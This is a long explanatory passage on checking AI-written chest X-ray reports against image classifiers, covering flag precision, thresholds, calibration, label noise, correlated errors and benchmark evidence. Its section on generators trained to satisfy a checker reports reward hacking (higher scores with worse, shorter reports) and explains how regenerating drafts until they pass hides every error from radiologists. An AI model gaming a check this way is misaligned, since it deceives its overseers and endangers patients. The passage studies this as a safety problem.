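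The test's largest gap is that it doesn't measure whether the flagged reports are wrong. If the classifier wrongly scores effusion at 0.9 and the report correctly reads "no effusion", RAD-LINTER should flag the pair, and the test counts that flag as a success. The 98.5% figure therefore shows how well the software compares a text with a list of numbers, but it doesn't show how many flags would lead a radiologist to a real mistake. To find that out, Cheng and colleagues propose running the checker on films paired with their own reports and having radiologists judge a sample of the flags.

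## When report and classifier disagree, how likely is the report to be wrong?

When a draft and a classifier disagree, the draft may be wrong, the classifier may be wrong, or the labeller may have mislabelled a correct draft. A second look at the film improves the report only if the draft is wrong. Flag precision is the share of flagged disagreements in which the draft is wrong. It can be very low for a rare finding, even with a good classifier.

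### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 films, 200 (2%) show a pneumothorax. The report generator misses 30% of these and wrongly reports a pneumothorax on 1% of the other 9,800. An independent classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% checks the drafts. "Independent" means that the classifier is no less accurate on the films the draft got wrong than on the rest, which is optimistic, since some films are hard for any reader. We also assume that the labeller makes no mistakes, and that a draft that doesn't mention pneumothorax counts as denying it.

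| Film | Draft | Number of drafts | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Denies it (missed finding) | 60 | 51 |
| No pneumothorax | Denies it (correct) | 9,702 | 485 |
| No pneumothorax | Affirms it (unsupported finding) | 98 | 93 |
| Pneumothorax | Affirms it (correct) | 140 | 21 |

The draft is wrong in 51 of 536 cases (9.5%) when it reports no pneumothorax but the classifier's score is high, and in 93 of 114 cases (82%) when it reports a pneumothorax but the score is low.

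The classifier is equally good in both situations, but the drafts differ in how likely they were to be wrong before it was applied. Almost every draft that states there is no pneumothorax is right, so false alarms on 5% of those drafts far outnumber the 51 real misses. Only 238 drafts state that there is one, and 98 of those are wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers. In terms of odds:

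odds that a flagged draft is wrong = odds before the flag × (chance of a flag if the draft is wrong ÷ chance of a flag if it is right)

For missed findings this is 60/9,702 × 0.85/0.05, or about 0.105, which is a probability of 9.5%. For unsupported findings it is 98/140 × 0.95/0.15, or about 4.4, which is 82%. Written out in full, with π for the share of films that show the finding, m for the share of those that the draft misses, a for the share of the other films on which the draft invents it, and Se and Sp for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity:

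precision for missed findings = πm·Se / [πm·Se + (1 − π)(1 − a)(1 − Sp)]

precision for unsupported findings = (1 − π)a·Sp / [(1 − π)a·Sp + π(1 − m)(1 − Se)]

The formulas imply that flags are less likely to be right when the drafts are better. If the generator missed 10% of pneumothoraces instead of 30%, only 3.4% of the missed-finding flags would be right, because there would be fewer misses to find and just as many false alarms.

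Rarer findings have the same effect. Only 0.38% of the emergency films in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, the draft and classifier in the example would give a precision of about 2% for missed findings. The AI tool in that study detected every pneumothorax, but only 11% of the ones it marked as doubtful were real.

The invented classifier performs about as well as commercial ones. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, all of whom also had a chest CT. Pneumothorax was about as common as in the example (2.2%), and the tool had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. With those figures, 22% of the missed-finding flags in the example would be right. However,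 the sensitivity is based on only 21 cases, and Basar and colleagues excluded any pneumothorax that radiologists couldn't see on the film. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 films at one of the same hospitals and found that both had low precision for pneumothorax.

The figures so far assume a perfect labeller. If it instead misread 1% of the 9,702 correct denials as affirmations, 97 drafts would be mislabelled. The classifier would correctly give low scores to the films behind 92 of them, so those 92 drafts would be falsely flagged for an unsupported pneumothorax. These errors alone would reduce the precision of such flags from 82% to 45%. Misread affirmations matter much less because there are so few affirmations. For a rare finding, it is therefore worth testing how the labeller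 handles denials before testing anything else.

### A threshold for each direction

A hospital can't change how common pneumothorax is, but it can change the threshold. Here is the same example with three settings of the same imaginary classifier:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed-finding flags that are right | Unsupported-finding flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 57 of 1,997 (3%) | 78 of 85 (92%) |
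| Middle | 85% | 95% | 51 of 536 (9.5%) | 93 of 114 (82%) |
| High | 70% | 99% | 42 of 139 (30%) | 97 of 139 (70%) |

Raising the cut-off makes missed-finding flags more reliable but unsupported-finding flags less reliable. Flagging a missed pneumothorax requires strong evidence that one is there, and so a high cut-off, while flagging an invented one requires strong evidence that none is there, and so a low cut-off. With a single cut-off, a hospital can only improve one kind of flag by making the other worse. RAD-LINTER avoids this by using two cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.2, though Cheng and colleagues chose them to test the comparison step, not to suit any hospital's workload.

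Where to put each cut-off depends on what the errors cost. Let B be the benefit of catching an error and c the cost of one extra look at a film, in the same units. A flag is worth raising when

probability that the draft is wrong > c / B

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches nine more missed pneumothoraces and adds 388 false flags, or about 43 for each extra catch. That many may be acceptable for finding a collapsing lung that nobody has noticed, but it would be far too many for finding a slightly enlarged heart. The tradeoff is different when the report describes a pneumothorax that isn't there, because that error can lead to an unnecessary scan or even a chest drain, and there are far fewer flags to review.

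False flags also add up across findings, so a threshold that seems reasonable for one finding may be unusable for a whole list. If a classifier checks for 14 findings with 95% specificity for each, and its false alarms are independent, about half of normal films with correct drafts will get at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). At 99% specificity, the share is 13%.

### Classifiers at new hospitals

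All of this assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are known. In practice, a hospital usually has figures measured elsewhere, which are often inaccurate for its own patients.

The most useful recent test is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained two classifiers of different designs, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran both on held-out NIH films and on films from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The study didn't include reports, so the table gives the precision of the classifiers' positive calls.

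| Test films | Reference standard | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,834 from NIH | Labels taken from reports | 35.8% | 34.3% |
| 720 from Stanford | Consensus of three or five radiologists | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| 3,000 from Hanoi | Consensus of five radiologists | 43.4% | 37.0% |

Both had their lowest precision at NIH, even though they were trained on its films. This doesn't show that they work better elsewhere, because findings were much more common in the Stanford set (32% of films showed atelectasis, compared with 10% at NIH), and that alone raises precision. Some of the calls counted as false at NIH were also probably real findings that the labels had missed.

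The problem was the thresholds. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well a classifier ranks films, regardless of threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random film with the finding higher than a random film without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. On Stanford's films, DenseNet-121 still ranked well for pulmonary edema, with an AUROC of 0.83. But its scores had shifted, and at the threshold tuned on NIH films its sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1%. It found edema on one of the 121 films that showed it, and ViT-B/16 found it on none.

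In a report check, that failure would let drafts that missed edema pass. If the same threshold also decided what counts as absent, the check would flag almost every draft that correctly described edema.

A threshold carried over to a new archive can also produce too many false positives. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven classifier designs on each of four public archives and tested them on the other three without changing the thresholds. Sensitivity usually stayed high, but specificity fell sharply. For example, a DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR had a specificity of 78% on that archive but 25% on Stanford's films, averaged over six labels. A check built on it would flag about three quarters of correct denials in reports on Stanford's films. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.88 to 0.50, so no new threshold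 could have fixed the problem. That is far worse than anything in Chapagai and colleagues' results, perhaps because Rafferty and Rajan filtered their archives down to between 14,000 and 36,000 films each.

Commercial products also vary. In *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a tool used in primary care had an overall specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of 48%, so it would catch at most about half of the findings a draft report missed. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, researchers tested a tool made for adults on children without changing its thresholds. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, but its specificity was 82.3%, and 57% of its positive results were correct.

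### Can the classifier show when it is wrong?

Many products display a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the film that contributed most to a score. Chapagai and colleagues tested these maps and found that highlighting the right part of the lung is mostly not a reliable sign that a flag is correct.

Across 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct positive calls from wrong ones. For DenseNet-121, the AUROC was 0.48 at NIH and 0.49 at Stanford, no better than chance. In Hanoi it was 0.62, but the relationship was the reverse of the one the researchers had fitted at NIH, so adding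 the maps to their error detector made it worse. A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map looks sensible.

Confidence, measured as the distance between a score and the threshold, was better at separating correct positive calls from wrong ones. The AUROC was modest, between 0.61 and 0.69, but the separation held at all three sites. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive calls cut the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

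An older study, *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021), had more encouraging results. It trained small models to predict the mistakes of ten leading classifiers from the classifier's score and a few patient details such as age, with an average AUROC of 0.88. But those models were trained and tested on films from a single hospital, and the figure covers all decisions, including the many easy negatives. Identifying which positive calls are wrong at a hospital the classifier wasn't trained on is harder, and closer to what a report check needs.

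### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the films it scores at 0.8 for effusion have one. Halving a calibrated classifier's scores would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the films are ranked. The pass rule from Warr and colleagues uses the score as a measure of confidence, so it implicitly relies on calibration.

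A classifier that is calibrated for one group of patients may not be calibrated for another. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a research collection in which 20% of films show a pneumothorax. In that collection, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of pneumothorax, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds before seeing the score were 1 to 4, so the score multiplies them by 16. At a hospital where 2% of films show a pneumothorax, the starting odds are 1 to 49. If the films are otherwise similar, the same score means odds of 16 to 49, or about a 25% chance.

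The draft is also evidence. In the worked example, drafts that deny a pneumothorax are wrong 60 times for every 9,702 times they are right. Multiplying those odds by 16 gives a 9% probability that the draft missed a pneumothorax, yet the flag can display "0.8". A radiologist who reads 0.8 as the probability of a miss will soon stop trusting the number.

A hospital can recalibrate a classifier by fitting a simple curve from scores to observed frequencies on its own films, but it still has to choose a threshold. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared five ways of training the same classifier on VinDr-CXR, the collection the Hanoi films come from. The best calibrated version's scores differed from the true frequencies by about one percentage point on average, yet at its chosen thresholds it missed 67% of the rare findings. This can happen because calibration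 error is an average over all films, and for a rare finding nearly all films are easy negatives with scores near zero.

### Labels from films and labels from reports

So far "wrong" has meant wrong about the patient. But for most large archives, developers get the classifier's training labels by running a labeller over old reports. The classifier then learns to predict what a labeller would extract from a radiologist's report, which is slightly different from what the film shows.

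The labels can be poor. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to look at 120 films from each of two archives, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 films for each label. Depending on the reader and the archive, the radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and with 20% to 40% for pneumothorax. When a radiologist rejected a label, the original report usually supported the radiologist, as it did for 64 of 70 disputed films in CheXpert. This suggests that the labeller caused most of the errors. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they are much worse than text-only tests of these labellers would suggest, and 20 films per label is a small sample.

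Radiologists who see only the film describe different things from radiologists who write reports, so better labelling would not remove the problem. The clearest evidence is from *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). Two consultant radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 films without the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two also labelled the 650 reports without the films. No software was used for the labelling, so software errors can't explain the differences between the two sets of labels.

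Of 794 findings that the readers affirmed from the films, 59% counted as negative in the reports. Of 618 findings affirmed in the reports, 40% were negative on the film readings. The direction of disagreement depended on the finding. Readers saw atelectasis on 165 films, but the reports affirmed it for only 42 of them. The reports affirmed consolidation in 148 cases, but 93 of those were not positive on the film readings. The senior radiologist attributed much of the disagreement to clinical history. Someone who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may call a white patch consolidation, while someone who sees only the film may call it an opacity.

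Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers of the same films | 0.15 | not given here | 0.67 |
| Film labels against report labels | not given here | about 0.22 | about 0.55 |

<br>

Reading the reports was much easier. Agreement between the same two radiologists ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 on the four findings common enough to compare.

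Suppose a draft report omits atelectasis and is flagged because the classifier's atelectasis score is high. The draft has probably missed something on the film, but it may still match the report a radiologist would have written, because radiologists often leave atelectasis out. Whether the flag counts as right depends on which of these is the reference standard, so a figure for flag precision means little unless its source names the standard.

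The reference standard also affects which classifier looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of fine-tuned vision-language models by how well they detected atelectasis, once against the film labels and once against the report labels. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21, compared with about 0.96 for pleural effusion across all the models they tested.

### Shortcuts

A classifier can also be unreliable because of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in its training films but isn't a sign of the disease. Chest drains are the standard example. They are a treatment for pneumothorax, so films with a drain often show a pneumothorax, and a classifier that detects drains will score well on average. But a report check most needs to catch a missed pneumothorax in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet. If the classifier in the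 worked example had a sensitivity of only 60% for patients without a drain, and all 60 missed cases were among them, it would catch 36 instead of 51.

Image classifiers may also use the patient's history as a shortcut. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) trained text models to predict the labels of MIMIC-CXR films from discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays. Without the films, these models reached an AUROC of 0.71 for pneumothorax. They then paired each film labelled positive with a negative one from a patient whose history gave almost the same predicted risk. On the matched films, an image classifier's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion.

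One explanation is that the classifier was inferring the patient's history from the image. Another is that high-risk patients without the disease have old scars or other changes that look like it on an X-ray. Wang and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, for patients whose doctors already have reason to suspect a pneumothorax, the scores are less informative for checking reports than the headline figure implies.

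X-rays also carry signs of which hospital they came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify an X-ray's source archive, and it was right almost every time, probably helped by printed markers and differences in image processing. A classifier that can recognise the hospital can also learn how common each disease is there, and relying on those rates becomes misleading once the classifier is used elsewhere.

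### Differences between patient groups

Average figures can hide large differences between groups of patients. Earlier research, cited in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), found that chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. Askari and Golnari took the numerical summaries that three image encoders produce and erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple linear model could read from them. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often a classifier labelled sick patients as having no finding. They used the method to investigate the cause and don't present it as a ready-made fix.

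The choice of threshold also affects how many findings the classifier misses. On MIMIC-CXR, Pham and colleagues began with thresholds that maximised F1. The classifier missed 87% of rare findings overall and 95% in the worst-served racial group. They then changed only the thresholds for rare findings, choosing the ones that caught the most cases in the worst-served group while keeping precision at 5% or more on the tuning data. Misses fell to 74% overall and 88% in the worst-served group, but positive calls for rare findings tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. Even with these thresholds, a check using this classifier would overlook most rare findings that a draft report had missed.

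Some groups of patients get more false flags than others. On Stanford's films, Rafferty and Rajan's classifier had a similar sensitivity for women (78%) and men (75%), but its specificity was 57% for women and 80% for men. When a report correctly says that a finding is absent, the classifier would therefore flag it about twice as often for women. Specificity was 27% for patients under 40, compared with 73% for those aged 40 to 64. Young patients also tend to have less disease, so an even smaller share of their flags would be correct. A threshold that works tolerably for a hospital as a whole could therefore produce almost only false flags for them.

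## If report and classifier agree, is the report right?

Most drafts pass the check on most findings, and a busy radiologist will probably read a passed draft faster than a flagged one. The check's value therefore depends on how often a draft passes but is still wrong.

Warr and colleagues argue that a wrong draft should rarely pass the check, because it can pass only if the classifier makes the same mistake. If the draft's label for a finding is wrong with probability e_T, the classifier's label is wrong with probability e_I, and the errors are independent, both are wrong on the same film with probability e_T × e_I. For example, if drafts are wrong about a finding on 20% of films and the classifier is wrong on 15%, both would be wrong on only 3%.

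That 3% is a share of all films. A radiologist looking at a draft that has passed needs to know the share of passed drafts that are wrong, which is higher. The draft and the classifier agree when both are right (0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of films) or both are wrong (3%), so 71% of drafts pass. Of those, 3 in 71, or 4.2%, are wrong. The check catches 85% of the wrong drafts, the same as the classifier's overall accuracy.

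### When the errors are correlated

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how far two kinds of error occur together. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here "the draft is wrong" and "the classifier is wrong". It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two systems always fail together. The corrected formula is:

probability that both are wrong = e_T·e_I + φ√(e_T(1 − e_T)·e_I(1 − e_I))

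With error rates of 20% and 15%, the square root is about 0.143. The table shows what happens as φ rises.

| φ | Both wrong | Drafts flagged | Wrong drafts caught | Flags that are right | Passed drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 29.0% | 85% | 59% | 4.2% |
| 0.11 | 4.6% | 25.9% | 77% | 60% | 6.2% |
| 0.46 | 9.6% | 15.9% | 52% | 66% | 11.4% |
| 0.82 | 14.7% | 5.6% | 26% | 95% | 15.6% |

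The value 0.46 is only illustrative. It is the average for pairs of vision-language models in a benchmark described below, where values range from 0.11 to 0.82. At 0.46, the check catches about half of the wrong drafts, and 11.4% of the drafts that pass are wrong, which is lower than the 20% with no check but far higher than the 4.2% expected under independence.

As the correlation rises, more wrong drafts get through, even though the columns on flags show fewer flags and a larger share of them correct. A hospital that judged the check by its flags alone could therefore conclude that it had improved.

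For a rare finding, the share of passed drafts that are wrong can also mislead. In the pneumothorax example from the previous section, drafts missed 60 cases in 10,000 films. An independent classifier let 9 of these through among the 9,226 passed drafts that denied a pneumothorax, so 0.1% of those drafts were wrong. If correlated errors led the classifier to catch only half of the 60, the share would be 0.3%. Both shares look reassuringly low, but the second check lets through more than three times as many missed pneumothoraces. The difference is obvious in the detection rate, which falls from 85% to 50%.

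### N-version programming

Warr and colleagues borrowed the idea from N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in real systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs' outputs differed.

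The case for the method depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

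Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. For example, a program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of those tests. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if the two programs' failures were independent, they would be expected to share less than one.

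The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

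They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove each programmer's individual mistakes and leave the ones that programmers have in common. If so, once developers have fixed the errors peculiar to one report generator, a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones that other generators make too.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation implies, not that it is useless, and they limited the result to the one program they tested. Supporters of the method still objected, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that almost never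 fails. There has been renewed interest in the subject recently because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

Errors in reading chest X-rays are common enough to count, which is an advantage over flight software. At the rates used above, 500 films would contain about 15 joint errors if the errors were independent and about 48 if φ were 0.46. The disadvantage is that a finding is either present or absent, so if the draft and the classifier are both wrong about it, they always agree. Each program in the flight software experiment produced 241 results per test, so two programs could both be wrong and still disagree.

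### Why a generator and a classifier fail on the same films

Some films are hard for any reader, which is enough to correlate the errors of two otherwise unrelated systems. Suppose 80% of films are easy and 20% are hard. On easy films the draft is wrong 10% of the time and the classifier 5%; on hard films, 60% and 55%. The overall error rates are still 20% and 15%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both systems are wrong on 0.5% of easy films and 33% of hard ones. Overall, both are wrong on 7% of films, more than double the 3% from the simple formula, and φ is 0.28. The check catches 95% of the wrong drafts on easy films but only 45% on hard ones.

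Deferring to a radiologist when the classifier's score is near the middle should help, since hard films often get such scores. It won't help with errors the classifier makes confidently, which shared training data can produce.

Warr and colleagues' report generator, GenX, and the classifiers that checked it all learned from the same archive, MIMIC-CXR. GenX learned from the text of the reports, and the classifiers learned from the archive's labels, with any finding the report didn't mention counted as absent. Suppose the radiologists who wrote those reports often left out minor atelectasis, which the Cambridge film readings in the previous section suggest is realistic. The generator would learn to leave it out too, and the classifier would learn to give films with minor atelectasis a low score for it. If a draft then omitted the finding, the classifier would agree with the draft and the radiologist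 would get no flag.

Labeller errors can have the same effect. If the labeller that prepared the training data overlooked the phrase "heart is mildly enlarged", the classifier will learn that mildly enlarged hearts are normal and pass drafts that miss them.

Other errors come from the way reports are worded, and a classifier may be quite good at catching these because it produces no text. *RadJEPA* (2026) presents an image encoder for chest X-rays. Reports generated with it sometimes included a stock phrase ruling out both pleural effusion and pneumothorax when one of them was clearly present. This happened 33 times in one group of test reports, and 37 times when the same text decoder was used with a different encoder, RAD-DINO. Those totals don't show whether the errors fell on the same films, but changing the encoder made little difference, so the errors may well come from the decoder or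 its training reports. GenX's draft that missed a new effusion contained much the same phrase.

Sharing components makes the two systems more alike. Before training GenX to write reports, Warr and colleagues trained its image encoder, a standard network called ResNet-50, to classify the archive's 14 labels. One of their checks used a separate ResNet-50 trained on the same 14 labels, so it was very similar to the encoder. Drafts that passed this check had an average F1 of 42.3, lower than the 46.8 for all drafts without any check. Drafts that passed the check using the five single-finding classifiers averaged 54.3. Warr and colleagues attribute the difference to the 14-label classifier being less accurate, which may be the whole explanation. Its similarity to GenX's encoder could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

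In the extreme case, a draft is built from the output of the same classifier that checks it. Cheng and colleagues mention ChatCAD, a system that puts classifier outputs into a language model's prompt. If the text repeats those outputs faithfully, φ is 1 and checking it against the same classifier would catch none of that classifier's errors.

A report generator and a classifier from different companies may still have been trained on the same X-rays, because there are few large public archives of chest X-rays and developers reuse them heavily. For example, the training data for the classifier in RAD-LINTER included OpenI, the collection used for testing.

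### How often AI systems make the same errors

Nobody appears to have published the error correlation between a chest X-ray report generator and a classifier that checks its reports. Warr and colleagues assumed the errors were independent without measuring this. Cheng and colleagues paired reports with scores from other patients' films, so their tests can't measure the correlation either. The available evidence comes from related comparisons.

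The closest evidence is probably from Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put yes-or-no questions about chest films to several vision-language models and to a simple image-only classifier. They reported accuracy for each system separately, but a few of their counts allow a rough estimate of how much the systems' errors overlapped. On 452 questions about findings that were present, the classifier and the three vision-language models that made real use of the image were all correct 290 times. If their errors had been independent, their separate scores would have put that number at roughly 210 to 220, so the errors did cluster. But the classifier got only 22 of the questions wrong, so most of the clustering could be among the three vision-language models.

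The same experiment shows how two systems can agree while making little use of the film. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped each film for another patient's film with the opposite label and counted how many correct answers changed. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers. For atelectasis, three of the four changed under 6%. If two systems rarely change their answers about atelectasis when the film changes, their agreement is very weak evidence about the patient.

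#### Six models on the same films

The correlations in the table above come from *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026). Wang and Li gave 856 films from MIMIC-CXR to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to describe the film, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. An output counted as wrong if it affirmed a finding that wasn't in the labels from the original report or missed one that was. By that standard, the share of wrong outputs ranged from 61.9% to 82.3% across the models. Across the 15 pairs of models, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.46.

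These values compare vision-language models with each other, and mixing types of prompt inflates some of them. The models were wrong far more often when suggesting diagnoses than when answering yes or no, so any two would tend to fail together on the harder task. The highest value, 0.82, is for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. Wang and Li's error rates for each type of prompt imply that these two would have had a φ of about 0.55 even if their errors had been independent within each type.

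Both models answered yes to almost every yes-or-no question, which can explain most of the rest. The right answer was no for 21% of the questions, and each model was wrong on about 21%, presumably the same ones. Qwen2-VL usually answered no, and its correlation with Gemini was the lowest of all. So the range from 0.11 to 0.82 partly reflects the models' tendencies to answer yes or no, and the correlation between a generator and a classifier could fall inside or outside it.

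Of the six models, BiomedCLIP is the most like a classifier. It measures how well a film matches each finding on a fixed list and reports the findings that score above a threshold. On normal films it was wrong 7.6% of the time, while the other five models were wrong between 43% and 89% of the time. However correlated their errors were, BiomedCLIP and another model can't both have been wrong on more than 7.6% of normal films. So when any one of the other models was wrong on a normal film, BiomedCLIP was right at least 82% of the time. A check based on BiomedCLIP would have caught most of the invented disease on those films. It would have helped much less on films with real disease, where BiomedCLIP was wrong between 66% and 81% of the time and missed many findings.

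Wang and Li also tested whether the models could correct each other by voting. When a finding counted as present if any of the six models affirmed it, the rate of unsupported findings was 32.9% and the rate of missed findings was 12.4%. When at least three models had to affirm it, the rate of unsupported findings fell to 5.4%, but the rate of missed findings rose to 53.0%. The fall looks more impressive because the one-model rule is a very permissive starting point. Software that automatically deleted every finding the classifier didn't support would also risk missing more findings. Sending the disagreement to a radiologist avoids this risk but takes the radiologist's time.

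#### Shared wrong answers on hard cases

More recent models still share errors, at least on difficult cases. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and mostly with X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On one hip film, all seven missed a second fracture.

All the systems failed the same eleven cases, but about six such cases would be expected even if their failures were independent, because the systems failed 79% of the time overall. Agreement between pairs of systems is a better measure. On average, two systems got the same verdict, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected under independence, giving a φ of about 0.23.

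On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. But every case contained a feature that the clinicians expected to mislead an AI, and some of the wrong options were answers the systems had given when they had no options to choose from. So the benchmark is good evidence that systems from different companies can make the same mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do so on ordinary chest films.

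#### AI and human reports

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), in which radiologists marked errors in reports from Google's Flamingo-CXR and in the original human reports on the same films, without knowing which were which. Among films where at least one of the two reports had a clinically significant error, only one had such an error in 73% of the American cases and 79% of the Indian cases.

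Errors in the AI and human reports mostly fell on different films, but less often than they would have if they were independent. At the study's error rates, independent errors would have fallen on different films roughly 93% to 95% of the time. When the AI report had a serious error, the human report also had one about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time overall. Some of that overlap may come from reviewers who misread a film and marked two correct reports wrong.

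A human reader also has information that a classifier lacks. The original radiologists had the patient's history, earlier films and the full-resolution image, whereas Flamingo-CXR had one film at reduced resolution. Tanno and colleagues found that the AI had trouble with counting and location, such as confusing one-lead and two-lead pacemakers, while human errors were more often about severity. A classifier usually works from the same single film as the generator, so there is less reason to expect its errors to differ this much from the generator's.

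### Generators trained to satisfy a checker

The correlation can also rise after a hospital has measured it, if the developer retrains the generator. Many developers now use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its output receives a higher numerical reward. A labeller's score is a convenient reward because developers can compute it without a radiologist.

The method in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives extra weight to the words that most affect the labels CheXbert assigns. The researchers then used CheXbert to measure the accuracy of the resulting reports. A better score could mean that the reports are more accurate or that their wording suits CheXbert. A check that uses CheXbert to label the drafts would not distinguish between these explanations either.

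In other experiments, models raised a score without writing better reports, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward was RadGraph F1, which measures how well the findings and relations in a draft match those in the radiologist's report. Training improved that score and no other, and the reports became very short. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for correct findings placed them in the wrong regions of the film and did worse than a model trained with no reward. The choice of reward can also make training collapse. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that this happened early every time the reward was F1 on the CheXpert labels, so it used a measure of word overlap instead.

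None of these rewards came from an image classifier's scores. Using those scores as rewards would threaten the check more directly, though no published experiment appears to have tested this. A simple example shows the danger. As before, drafts are wrong on 20% of films and the classifier on 15%, with independent errors, but now the software regenerates any flagged draft until one passes. Every final draft then agrees with the classifier, so it is wrong on the 15% of films where the classifier is wrong, and the radiologist never sees a flag. If the software sent flagged drafts to a radiologist instead, errors would pass unflagged on only 3% of films.

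Training a generator to earn high scores from the classifier can also teach it the classifier's mistakes. A developer who wants to use a classifier in training can reduce this problem by reserving a second one for checking reports, ideally trained on X-rays from other hospitals with labels from radiologists who looked at the images. The generator and the second classifier would still tend to fail on the same hard X-rays, but the generator would have had no chance to learn the second classifier's mistakes.

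## Do these checks find errors in generated reports?

In published experiments, classifier checks removed many of the findings that report generators invented. There is much less evidence that the checks catch findings the generators miss. Almost all of the experiments score drafts against labels that software extracted from the radiologist's original report, so they measure agreement with that report, which can differ from what the X-ray shows.

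### The first audit

Warr and colleagues tested their pass rule on drafts that GenX wrote for 2,607 studies from MIMIC-CXR. Five small classifiers, one per finding, checked the drafts. The table gives F1 as a percentage, with the share of drafts that passed in brackets.

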